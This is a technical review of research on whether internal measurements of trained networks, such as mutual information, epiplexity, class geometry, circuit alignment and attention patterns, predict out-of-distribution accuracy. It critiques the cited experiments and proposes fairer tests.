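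Most of the networks compressed their input, with I(X;Z), the information retained about it, falling by at least a quarter from its maximum. Of the 19 rank correlations between I(X;Z) and validation accuracy, 12 were significantly positive, meaning that networks that retained more information did better, and four were significantly negative. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.64 for one convolutional design and +0.49 for a variant with different layer widths. I(X;Z) alone does not show whether a representation compressed by losing irrelevant detail or by losing what the task needs, both of which Nothnagel and Geiger suggest can happen.

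The dispute has left little support for the claim that compression explains generalisation. The experiments also used in-distribution data, so even a consistent correlation would not have shown that compression is linked to performance under distribution shift.

### Low input information as a warning

*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) treats low mutual information between a network's inputs and its representations as a sign of shortcut learning. A shortcut such as the presence of grass takes few bits to encode, so a network that relies on it can discard almost everything else in the input.

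One way to keep I(X;Z) finite is to study infinitely wide networks, for which theory describes the whole course of training. For any input, the outputs of an ensemble of such networks with different random starting weights follow a normal distribution. This spread acts as noise, so I(X;Z) is finite and researchers can calculate an upper bound on it. But the result describes an infinite ensemble, not the single finite network that a developer has.

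Adnan and colleagues trained such networks to separate odd from even handwritten digits, with a small white patch in one corner of every even training image. Input information rose at first and then dropped sharply. The loss on images without patches started to increase after the drop began. Input information fell much less when only some of the even digits had the patch, and its final value was lower when more of them had it.

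They also trained on 100 photographs of faces from CelebA in which every man had black hair and every woman blond hair. Input information settled at a lower level than on data without this shortcut.

These comparisons are between networks trained with and without a shortcut. As with the entropy of neurons, a developer usually has no clean reference for what value is normal. They could notice a sharp drop during training without a reference, but the drop was clearest when the patch predicted the label perfectly. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also interpreted such a drop as the reason networks generalise well.

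### Low input information as reassurance

*Bounding generalization error with input compression* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2022) links low input information to good generalisation. It tests a bound on the generalisation gap, which is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on ID test data. Three researchers worked on both this paper and the one by Adnan and colleagues, and both papers use infinitely wide networks.

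The bound starts from a standard result that the gap depends on how many different labelling rules a learner could have chosen. A representation with I(X;Z) bits of input information separates the inputs into about 2^I(X;Z) groups. With two classes, there are 2 to the power of that number of ways to label the groups. Substituting the logarithm of this count into the standard result gives

gap < √[ (2^I(X;Z) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ],

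where N is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 13% for 5 bits of input information and 36% for 8 bits.

Galloway and colleagues tried to falsify the bound with thousands of networks trained on pairs of classes from five image datasets. It should have held in about 95% of cases. In their first experiment, it held in all cases for handwritten digits and clothing, in 94% of cases for satellite images, in 59% for CIFAR-10 and in 45% for photographs of house numbers. It held more often among accurate networks, but selecting those requires test data.

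The bound ranked networks only moderately well. Among networks with 100% training accuracy, its rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the gap was between 0.19 and 0.39 on the five datasets. In a second experiment covering every pair of classes, training accuracy alone had a higher median correlation with the gap than the bound did.

The paper has some evidence about shifted data, from images with added noise. On one satellite task, stronger regularisation lowered the bound from 50% to 15%, while the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on noisy images fell from 38% to 10%. The experiment varied only the regularisation and the length of training. Added noise also differs from a spurious feature that stops predicting the label.

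The two readings of low input information are compatible because they concern different data. A network that recorded only the white patch would have about 1 bit of input information, so with 1,000 examples its gap should be below about 5%. This limit would hold for test images with the patch in the same places, but the network would fail on images without patches. Galloway and colleagues also found more input information in networks trained to fit random labels than in networks that fitted the real labels equally well. Low input information can accompany a shortcut and high input information can accompany memorisation, as with the entropy of single neurons.

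### What compression can discard

Compression can also remove information that had no use in training but becomes important later. *Domain Feature Collapse* proves that, when training uses a single domain, such as X-rays, a sufficient representation that minimises the bottleneck objective contains no information about domain features. Retaining them would increase I(X;Z) without increasing I(Z;Y). The proof divides the input into class features and domain features and assumes the two are independent.

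*Domain Feature Collapse* gives the example of a classifier that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur. Colour did not help to separate the training classes, so the classifier ignores Barney's colour.

In the experiments, a detector that accepted 95% of familiar medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like them. The next comparison uses the same measure, the share of unfamiliar images a detector wrongly accepts, on several single-domain datasets.

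| Features used by the detector | Images from another domain | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on varied images, then trained on the single domain | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Pretrained on varied images only | 0.9% | 79.7% |

Training on the single domain made new classes easier to recognise but made images from other domains harder to recognise. This fits the theory, although the two rows also use different networks and detectors.

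The theorem assumes ideal compression, which real training may not achieve. It is also informative only about domain features that vary within the training set. If every training image is an X-ray, for example, that feature never varies, so its mutual information with any representation is zero on the training data. The experiments measure OOD detection, not accuracy on OOD data.

### Epiplexity

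Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much structure a dataset contains for a learner with limited computing power. It is a property of the data and the computing budget, so a developer would use it to choose training data instead of a trained model. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to datasets and run within a time limit, find the one that minimises

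|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and D is the dataset. The length of this best program is the epiplexity. The other term, which Finzi and colleagues call time-bounded entropy, is the part of the data that remains unpredictable.

A million fair coin flips have close to zero epiplexity and a million bits of entropy, because a very short program that assigns equal probabilities predicts them as well as any other program. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little epiplexity and little entropy. Epiplexity is high when a long program predicts the data much better than a short one does, as with text.

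For labelled data, conditional epiplexity measures the length of the program that predicts labels from inputs. Suppose a short program detects grass and predicts about 95% of the cow labels correctly. Another program recognises cows and predicts about 99% correctly, but is 100,000 bits longer. If both give well-calibrated probabilities, the better predictions save about 0.21 bits per photograph. The longer program therefore minimises the total description length only if there are more than about 490,000 photographs. With fewer, the conditional epiplexity is the length of the grass program.

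Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information training has put into the weights. Their simpler proxy is the area between the loss curve and the final loss:

epiplexity ≈ Σ [ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(xᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(xᵢ) ],

where Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on example xᵢ. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays at 3, the area is a million bits. Random data give almost no area because the loss never falls, and very simple data give little because it falls at once.

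This proxy relies on a heuristic argument and is not a strict bound. The more rigorous alternative trains a student model on data generated by a teacher model and adds up the divergence between their predictions at each step. This typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as computing the proxy. The proxy usually gives values several times larger, but the two often rank datasets similarly.

### The evidence on epiplexity and OOD performance

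Finzi and colleagues argue that a model can reuse learned structure on new tasks, so data with higher epiplexity should tend to give better OOD performance. Their most controlled test uses chess games in two formats. One gives the moves and then the final board position, while the other gives the board first, so the model has to work out which moves could have led to it. With enough computing power, the board-first format had higher epiplexity but was harder to predict.

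They then fine-tuned both models on two new tasks. The models were about equally good at choosing the best move in chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, even though its training loss was higher.

Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. In samples of equal size, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, in which over 99% of the information was random. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's high epiplexity helps explain why pretraining on it transfers so widely. They also re-examined an earlier experiment on language models with 1.3 billion parameters. A method that samples more from the sources on which loss is falling fastest produced higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling, and did better on downstream tasks and on two outside text collections.

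Finzi and colleagues describe these results as a correlation, but the chess and language-model experiments each compare only two options. The comparison of text and images offers an explanation for a known difference. These results do not show how often epiplexity would identify the better of two new datasets. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity does not guarantee OOD generalisation, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a particular task.

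### Li's counterexample

*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) constructs a case in which a score for overall structure favours the wrong dataset. Each example is a sequence of 64 tokens. The first 58 are background made of nested and repeated patterns, and the last six contain two content tokens and an answer. In informative examples, the answer records whether the two content tokens belong to the same hidden group; in the others, it is random.

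Corpus A has a highly regular background but only 10% informative examples, while corpus B has a much less regular background and 95% informative examples. Li trained a four-layer Transformer on 50,000 sequences from each corpus, then froze it and trained a probe to predict the answer. The OOD test changed the background's tokens and repetitions but kept the rule for the answer.

The score was the negative of the best validation loss, apart from a tiny term for model size that was the same for both corpora. It was always higher for A than for B, because a regular background is easy to predict, but OOD accuracy was higher for B in two of the three runs. Accuracy differences in the table are in percentage points.

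| Random seed | Score, A minus B | OOD accuracy, B minus A | OOD accuracy on informative examples, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.24 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| 123 | 1.24 | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| 456 | 1.22 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 1.23 | 23.9 | 25.6 |

Li also varied the background and the informative part separately. When the corpora differed only in their backgrounds, the score still favoured A by 1.27, but the mean difference in OOD accuracy shrank to 0.6 points. When they differed only in the informative part, the score favoured B by 0.04, and B was 1.6 points more accurate. The background therefore accounts for almost all of the difference in score.

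Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the test labels instead of the representations. The shift changes only the background, so each corpus's OOD test presumably keeps its own share of random answers. No probe could then score much above 54% on corpus A, whereas the limit on B would be about 97%. The last column avoids this problem by training and testing the probe only on informative examples, but this leaves about 5,000 labelled training examples for A and 47,500 for B. The same limits suggest that the network trained on B with seed 42 barely learned the rule, since its accuracy was slightly below A's.

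Li's score also differs from the proxies that Finzi and colleagues use. It measures only how low the loss gets, while their simpler proxy measures how far the loss falls during training and how long that takes. A string of alternating 0s and 1s would have an excellent score and almost no epiplexity, so the experiment does not test epiplexity directly. Li's theoretical argument applies more broadly, to any score that rises with learnable background structure, whether or not that structure helps with the task.

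One genuine reversal refutes the strict rule that a dataset with a higher score never gives lower OOD accuracy, but it does not refute a correlation, which allows exceptions. If the score correctly ordered 44 of the 45 pairs among ten datasets, Kendall's τ would still be 0.96. Li designed the two corpora to produce a reversal, so the result is not evidence of how common reversals are among real datasets. Li accepts that a positive correlation can hold where the most learnable structure is also relevant to the task.

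Label information would have ranked these corpora correctly if the networks had learned the rule. The content tokens carry at most about 0.06 bits about the answer in corpus A and 0.87 bits in corpus B. But a probe's accuracy on in-distribution data would have given the same ranking, and the shift did not change the rule for the answer.

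## Rival indicators and what a fair comparison shows

An internal measurement has to improve on ID accuracy to be worth the extra work, so a comparison of indicators starts there.

### ID accuracy as the baseline

ID accuracy is a fairly good guide to OOD accuracy when the candidate models differ a lot. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained 48 image classifiers on PACS, a dataset with seven object classes shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The classifiers combined four network designs, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. The researchers trained each classifier on three styles and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy on held-out images in the training styles had a rank correlation of 0.73 with accuracy in the new style. On two harder datasets of the same kind, Office-Home (65 classes)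 and DomainNet (345 classes), the correlations were 0.68 and 0.62.

Several more elaborate measures did worse on PACS. The sharpness of the training loss around the weights had a correlation of 0.14, and a measure based on the size of the weights had 0.37. The best of three measures of how similar activations are across styles reached 0.58.

ID accuracy is also a good predictor of performance on corrupted images. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on versions of its images with added noise, fog, altered brightness and similar corruptions. ID accuracy was the strongest of their predictors, though it was not reliable in every case.

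The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy weakens when all the candidates have similar ID accuracy, partly because of sampling error. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a developer can hardly tell whether a network that scores 95.1% is better than one that scores 94.8%. Developers are usually in this position after discarding the weak models, which is when an internal measurement would be most useful.

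### Predictors that use unlabelled data from the new setting

Some methods predict OOD accuracy from unlabelled inputs collected in the new setting. One of them, average thresholded confidence (ATC; Garg et al.), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID predictions above it equals the model's ID accuracy. For example, if a model is 90% accurate on ID data and 90% of its predictions there have a confidence above 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If only 70% of its predictions in the new setting exceed 0.6, the predicted accuracy is 70%.

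*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The table gives rank correlations with OOD accuracy for the four methods that did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether a prediction stays the same when the input is slightly altered. Agreement measures how often different models make the same prediction. COTT compares the predicted labels on OOD data with the true labels on ID data.

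| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PACS | image style | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | background no longer matches bird | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | hair colour no longer matches gender | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
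| CheXpert | patient group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The methods work well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies mostly used, and badly on the last three datasets, where the test set is a group that the models handle poorly. Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. The CelebA test set consists of blond men, and a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classifies them as not blond. To check whether small subgroups alone caused the failure, they made predictions separately for each class in PACS, where no strong spurious feature defines the groups. The failure did not recur, and the average correlation over five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 for each class.

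These methods have an easier task than an intrinsic indicator because they use each model's responses to the inputs it will actually receive. They can therefore give different predictions for two hospitals, which an intrinsic indicator cannot. Given this advantage, their failure on spurious features is evidence against label information, though not conclusive, because most of the ten methods use a model's outputs, and measuring its activations might detect something the outputs don't show.

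### The shape of each class's activations

Chou and colleagues measure the geometry of activations, using the same data that label information requires: ID examples, their labels and the activations of the layer before the head. They treat the activations of each class as a cloud of points and ask how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. Suppose that someone projects the clouds onto a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable at least half the time. It depends on three properties of the clouds:

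N_crit = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)],

where P is the number of classes. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which the activations of a class vary, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. R is the spread of each cloud relative to its centre. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network shrinks the clouds without making them easier to separate. It approaches 0 if every class collapses to a single point.

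With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is about 11. Halving D lowers it to about 6, so compact classes are easier to separate. A low dimension might therefore seem to be a good sign.

Chou and colleagues found the opposite when the new task had different classes. They trained several families of image network on CIFAR-10 with two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network reached over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its activations for the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and used that classifier's accuracy to measure OOD performance.

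OOD performance varied widely among networks with almost the same ID accuracy. Networks with higher D and Ψ consistently did better, whereas ID accuracy and simple statistics such as the share of active units had weak and inconsistent correlations with OOD performance. The pattern was similar when Chou and colleagues measured the geometry on training images. It also appeared with the participation ratio, a simpler measure of dimension:

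participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of a class's activations along its i-th principal direction. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10. One variance of 1 and nine of 0.01 give a ratio of 1.2.

Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and utility as signs that a network has specialised too much in its training task. Untrained networks also have a high dimension, so high dimension alone is not a good sign. The comparison makes sense only between networks that have learned the ID task about equally well.

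Some of the relationship between mutual information and out-of-distribution generalisation may reflect the training settings. Zhang and Bottou found that weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 but sharply lowered transfer to CIFAR-100. Weight decay is also one of the settings that Chou and colleagues varied, so a developer who knows how strongly each network was regularised might predict part of their result without measuring any activations.

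### The test on ImageNet weights

A second experiment used networks that others had trained. The PyTorch library offers two sets of weights, v1 and v2, for each of 20 network designs, and the v2 weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues predicted that the set with higher D and Ψ would transfer better, and made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or the differences were within measurement error. They then trained linear classifiers for nine new tasks, including identifying flowers, cars, aircraft and skin conditions.

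The paper reports that the prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), against 37% for ID accuracy. The 126 comparisons come from the 14 designs in the table of results, although the text mentions 15. The 37% figure equals 67 out of 180, so it apparently covers all 20 designs. By a count from the published accuracies, ID accuracy was right in 40 of the same 126 comparisons (32%).

This comparison makes the geometric measures look better than they are, because v2 always has higher ID accuracy but usually transferred worse. Always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons.

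| Network designs | Comparisons | D and Ψ right | Always choosing v1 right | ID accuracy right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 72 | 58 | 58 | 14 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Three vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 126 | 92 | 85 | 40 |

The table counts the one tied comparison as wrong for every method. D and Ψ favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 designs, so they differed from the constant rule only on Wide ResNet-50, and their whole advantage of seven comparisons comes from that network. Their prediction for it was correct and went against the general pattern, which is encouraging, but one network is little evidence.

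D and Ψ failed most clearly on the two largest vision transformers. Both indicators favoured the v1 weights for both models, but this was right in only five of 18 comparisons. On the iNaturalist species dataset, v2 was ahead by about ten percentage points for the largest transformer and eight for the next largest. Judging by their names, the v1 weights add only a linear classifier for ImageNet, while the v2 weights come from training the whole network on it, so the two sets differ in more than the details of a training recipe.

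ID accuracy was also a better guide on some tasks than on others. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, it correctly favoured v2 for 11 of the 14 designs. This task is unusually close to the original one, because ImageNet already contains many dog breeds. But on aircraft, v1 was often ahead by more than ten points. ID accuracy may be a better guide when the new task is more like the original.

Other measures, including the participation ratio and a measure of how far each class has collapsed towards a point, were right in 62% to 76% of their comparisons. Some did slightly better than D and Ψ together. The experiment therefore supports a general link between over-compressed classes and poor transfer more than it supports any particular formula.

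### Why label information would miss this difference

By Fano's inequality, the mutual information between activations and labels differs by at most 0.11 bits across the CIFAR-10 networks on their training images, although the networks transfer very differently. It can vary more on test images, where accuracy is lower, but some of that variation would follow in-distribution accuracy, which predicted transfer poorly.

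Better estimates wouldn't solve the problem, because label information doesn't measure the property that varied, which is how much detail a network keeps within each class. Suppose one network maps every dog to almost the same point, while another keeps differences in breed, size and posture. If neither confuses dogs with other classes, both have the maximum label information, but only the second is useful for a new task that requires telling breeds apart.

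The chain rule separates the two kinds of information. Since a network computes Z from the input X alone,

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z | Y).

The last term measures how much information the representation retains about an input beyond its class. The two networks in the example have the same I(Z;Y) but retain different amounts of this information. The amount is usually infinite in a network without noise, but the dimension of each class's activations is finite and may serve as a rough substitute. On this reading, the results of Chou and colleagues are evidence that discarding input information can be harmful when the classes change.

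Like the transfer experiments of Zhang and Bottou, this experiment uses new classes and a new classifier, so it tests the representation and not the original head. The link between dimension and OOD accuracy did not hold on the corrupted images, which are closer to the usual case, where the labels and the head stay the same.

### Comparing circuits across domains

Banerjee and colleagues propose the Circuit Alignment Score, which measures whether a network uses the same internal components for a class in different domains, such as photographs and paintings. A circuit here is a small graph of the neurons that most affect the prediction of one class. The method has four steps:

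1. Insert small trainable modules into a frozen pretrained network, and train them and a new head on the source domains.
2. For each class and domain, set one neuron at a time to zero and record how much the output for the correct class changes. Keep the neurons with the largest effects.
3. Set each of those neurons to zero again, and connect it to the selected neurons in the next module whose activations change.
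4. Compare the resulting graphs with a kernel, a function that gives 1 for identical graphs and lower values for less similar ones.

The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different domains, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

Across the 48 classifiers, the circuit score had a rank correlation with OOD accuracy of 0.88 on PACS, 0.82 on Office-Home and 0.79 on DomainNet. Banerjee and colleagues emphasise the contrast with measures of activation similarity, the best of which reached 0.58 on PACS. ID accuracy is a stronger rival, with a correlation about 0.15 lower than the circuit score's on each dataset. They also found that, to find the best model for cartoons, a developer would have to test the top five models ranked by circuit score or the top seven ranked by ID accuracy.

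Much of this advantage depends on the choice of kernel. The main results use a kernel that counts small tree-shaped patterns. With a kernel that counts shared random walks, the correlations were about 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64, barely above those of ID accuracy.

The score's correlation with true OOD accuracy also depends on how many neurons are kept per layer. The reported results use 30 on PACS, 60 on Office-Home and 164 on DomainNet, the numbers that gave the highest correlation on each dataset. Datasets with more classes may well need larger circuits, but a developer without OOD labels could not choose the number this way. The correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.78 on Office-Home with 30 neurons, and from 0.79 to 0.70 on DomainNet with 40. In both cases the score still correlates better than ID accuracy does, but by a smaller margin.

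Differences in training objective could also explain the high correlations. On PACS, classifiers trained with IRM had high scores and high OOD accuracy, while those trained in the ordinary way were low on both. A measure that only distinguished between training objectives would still rank many pairs correctly. Banerjee and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 within a single network design, but the models of each design were still trained with all four objectives. They note that the score separates models with different objectives more easily than models with the same one. IRM's success here is also unusual, since it was among the worst methods in the experiments of Reddy and colleagues.

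### What the circuit proofs establish

Banerjee and colleagues present a proof that no measure based on activations can distinguish a robust network from one that isn't. They start with any network and construct a second one that produces the same final-layer activations for every source input but uses different neurons to compute them. A measure that depends only on those activations gives both networks the same value. They call the second network "non-robust" because its circuits differ from those of the first.

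OOD accuracy doesn't appear in this argument. If the two networks compute the same function on all inputs, they have the same accuracy everywhere, and a measure that ranks one above the other is wrong. Suppose a network contains two identical copies of a neuron and uses one for photographs and the other for paintings. Its circuits differ between the domains, which lowers the circuit score, but its predictions are no worse. The proof also covers only the final-layer activations, so a measure that used every layer might detect the change of circuit.

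If the two networks instead agree on source data but differ elsewhere, their OOD accuracy can differ, but the circuit score has the same weakness. For example, an added neuron might output zero for every photograph, painting and cartoon, and become active only for sketches. Setting it to zero changes nothing on the source domains, so it belongs to no circuit and the score stays the same. It could still make every prediction on sketches wrong. Examining circuits therefore does not remove the general limit on ID measurements.

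A second result is that a network with perfect accuracy in every domain must have stable circuits. The proof assumes that, for any two domains, each class has some inputs that could occur in both. PACS does not meet this assumption, because no image is both a photograph and a sketch. The result also doesn't show the converse, that stable circuits imply high accuracy, which an indicator needs.

The third result is a guarantee about ranking. Let m be the true difference between two models' average scores over all domains, and σ² the variance of that difference from one domain to another. If M domains are drawn at random, the probability of ranking the two scores in the wrong order is at most

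σ² / (M × m²).

With three domains and σ equal to m, the limit is 33%. This limit concerns only how well a few domains represent all of them. To connect the scores with performance, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher average score. They say they have not proved this, and they test it through the correlations. A correlation of 0.88 suggests that the assumption holds for most pairs of models, but the guarantee can't count as separate evidence for the score, because it already assumes that the score rises with OOD accuracy.

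### The data that the circuit score needs

The method needs labelled images from the source domains to train the modules and find the circuits, although the abstract describes the score as a prediction from the weights alone. It needs no data from the target domain, so it is an intrinsic indicator in the same sense as the measures that compare training environments. With a single source domain there is nothing to compare, and the correlation with OOD accuracy falls to between 0.39 and 0.52.

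The information measure closest to the circuit-based one is I(Z;E | Y), the information that activations carry about the environment among examples of the same class. Both measure whether a network treats a class the same way across domains, so comparing them directly would show whether tracing circuits is worth the additional work. The activation measures that Banerjee and colleagues tested don't use class labels in this way, so their poor results are only weak evidence about label information.

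### Attention patterns and the rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ruled out ID accuracy as an explanation by studying models that would score equally on nearly all ID tests. They trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket sequences. In the training data, a model could find the right answer by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. The OOD sequences had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so the two rules gave different answers.

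Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on ID data. On the OOD sequences, where Li and colleagues counted the nesting rule as correct, accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. With two equally common labels, Fano's inequality implies that ID label information at the layer before the head differs by at most 0.08 bits between a model that got every OOD sequence wrong and one that got every one right.

Li and colleagues looked instead at attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a sequence. Some attention heads, which each compute one set of these weights, distinguished positions where the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones from positions where they did not. Models with a head that did this on ID data usually followed the nesting rule on OOD data. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head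 scored above 50% on the OOD sequences, and 68% of those that scored above 50% had such a head.

The head could predict the behaviour without causing it. When Li and colleagues made the attention weights uniform, models with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, but models with another type followed it more often. An indicator can therefore be useful even if the measured component doesn't produce the good performance, as long as the two remain associated.

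They also tested whether the indicator predicted better than knowing how each model was trained. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule higher than one that does not. Random guessing gives 0.5. The "unseen settings" are combinations of depth and weight decay not used to fit the predictors.

| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unseen settings |
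|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When a model's training settings were familiar, they predicted its out-of-distribution generalisation better than measures of its internals did. For unseen combinations of settings, they were almost useless, while the attention measures still worked fairly well. An experiment that tested only familiar settings would have missed this main advantage of measuring the model.

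Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds. An attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", predicted which of two grammatical rules a model would follow, with a score of 0.76 on the same scale.

Both experiments used simple tasks with two known rules, and the researchers knew which rule the OOD test would favour. The particular attention head was a natural choice only because they knew this. The general statistics required less insight into the task, but they still needed a predictor trained on models with known OOD behaviour. Developers of larger models seldom know the possible rules in advance.

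### A fair test of label information

These studies don't compare label information with the other measures, so their results don't directly show how it would rank, but they do suggest how to test it.

The models should have similar cross-entropy on in-distribution data and closely matched in-distribution accuracy, for instance within half a percentage point, so that a model that is merely better trained gains no advantage. A head's cross-entropy already gives a lower bound on label information, and any developer can compute it from the model's outputs, so a probe has to add something beyond it.

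A fair comparison needs many models. If an indicator is unrelated to OOD accuracy, its rank correlation over n independent models has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1). This is 0.50 for five models, 0.33 for ten and 0.10 for 100, so the perfect rankings of five networks by Bansal and colleagues need confirmation. Networks that share a design and a training recipe are not fully independent, so the standard error for 100 of them may be larger than 0.10.

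Researchers should choose the layer, probe type and estimator using some network designs and report results on others. They should also hold out whole training recipes and include a baseline that uses each model's settings but not its activations. Li and colleagues' results show how much a random split can conceal. Held-out network designs are a particularly hard test for label information, because layers of different widths may need different amounts of data to train equally accurate probes.

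The test should also cover several kinds of shift and report results for each separately. Corrupted inputs, data from new hospitals, reversed spurious correlations and new classes test a representation in different ways, so an average could hide the fact that an indicator works for one shift and misleads for another. For each shift that keeps the same set of labels, researchers should record the accuracy of both the original head and a new head trained on OOD labels. Mutual information with the labels could plausibly predict the new head's accuracy without predicting the original head's.

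### Scoring what an indicator adds

A plain correlation doesn't show whether an indicator adds anything to what a developer already knows. The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, addressed this problem for the gap between training accuracy and ID test accuracy. Its score compares pairs of networks. Let V_m record which network in a pair has the higher value of the indicator, V_g which has the larger gap, and U the training settings of the pair. The score is based on

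I(V_m; V_g | U) / H(V_g | U).

Once the settings of two networks are known, some uncertainty remains about which network is better. The competition measured the share of that uncertainty that an indicator removes. It took the lowest value over different choices of settings, so that an indicator could not succeed merely by detecting, for example, which network was deeper.

For OOD performance, V_g would record which of two networks has the higher OOD accuracy, and U would include which has the higher ID accuracy. Suppose label information ranks 75% of pairs correctly, with errors equally common in both directions. Its ranking alone then provides 0.19 bits about which network has the higher OOD accuracy. But if it always ranks the networks in the same order as ID accuracy, it provides 0 bits once the ID ranking is known.

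The same calculation makes the ImageNet results look more modest. If the single tie counts as a win for v2, the uncertainty about which weights transfer better is 0.91 bits. ID accuracy favoured v2 in all 126 comparisons, so conditioning on its ranking removes none of this uncertainty. Always choosing v1 is right 67% of the time but also removes none, because the choice never varies. D and Ψ are right 73% of the time and remove 0.08 bits, or about 8%.

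Much of the material for such a test already exists. Yu and colleagues have released their 1,444 models, and Li and colleagues have released the 270 models trained on brackets, along with the data. A researcher could fit the same probes to every model in these collections and compare the results with the accuracies already measured. The bracket models would be a hard test because their label information can hardly vary. Tasks with many classes and moderate ID accuracy would be more likely to reveal any value the indicator adds.
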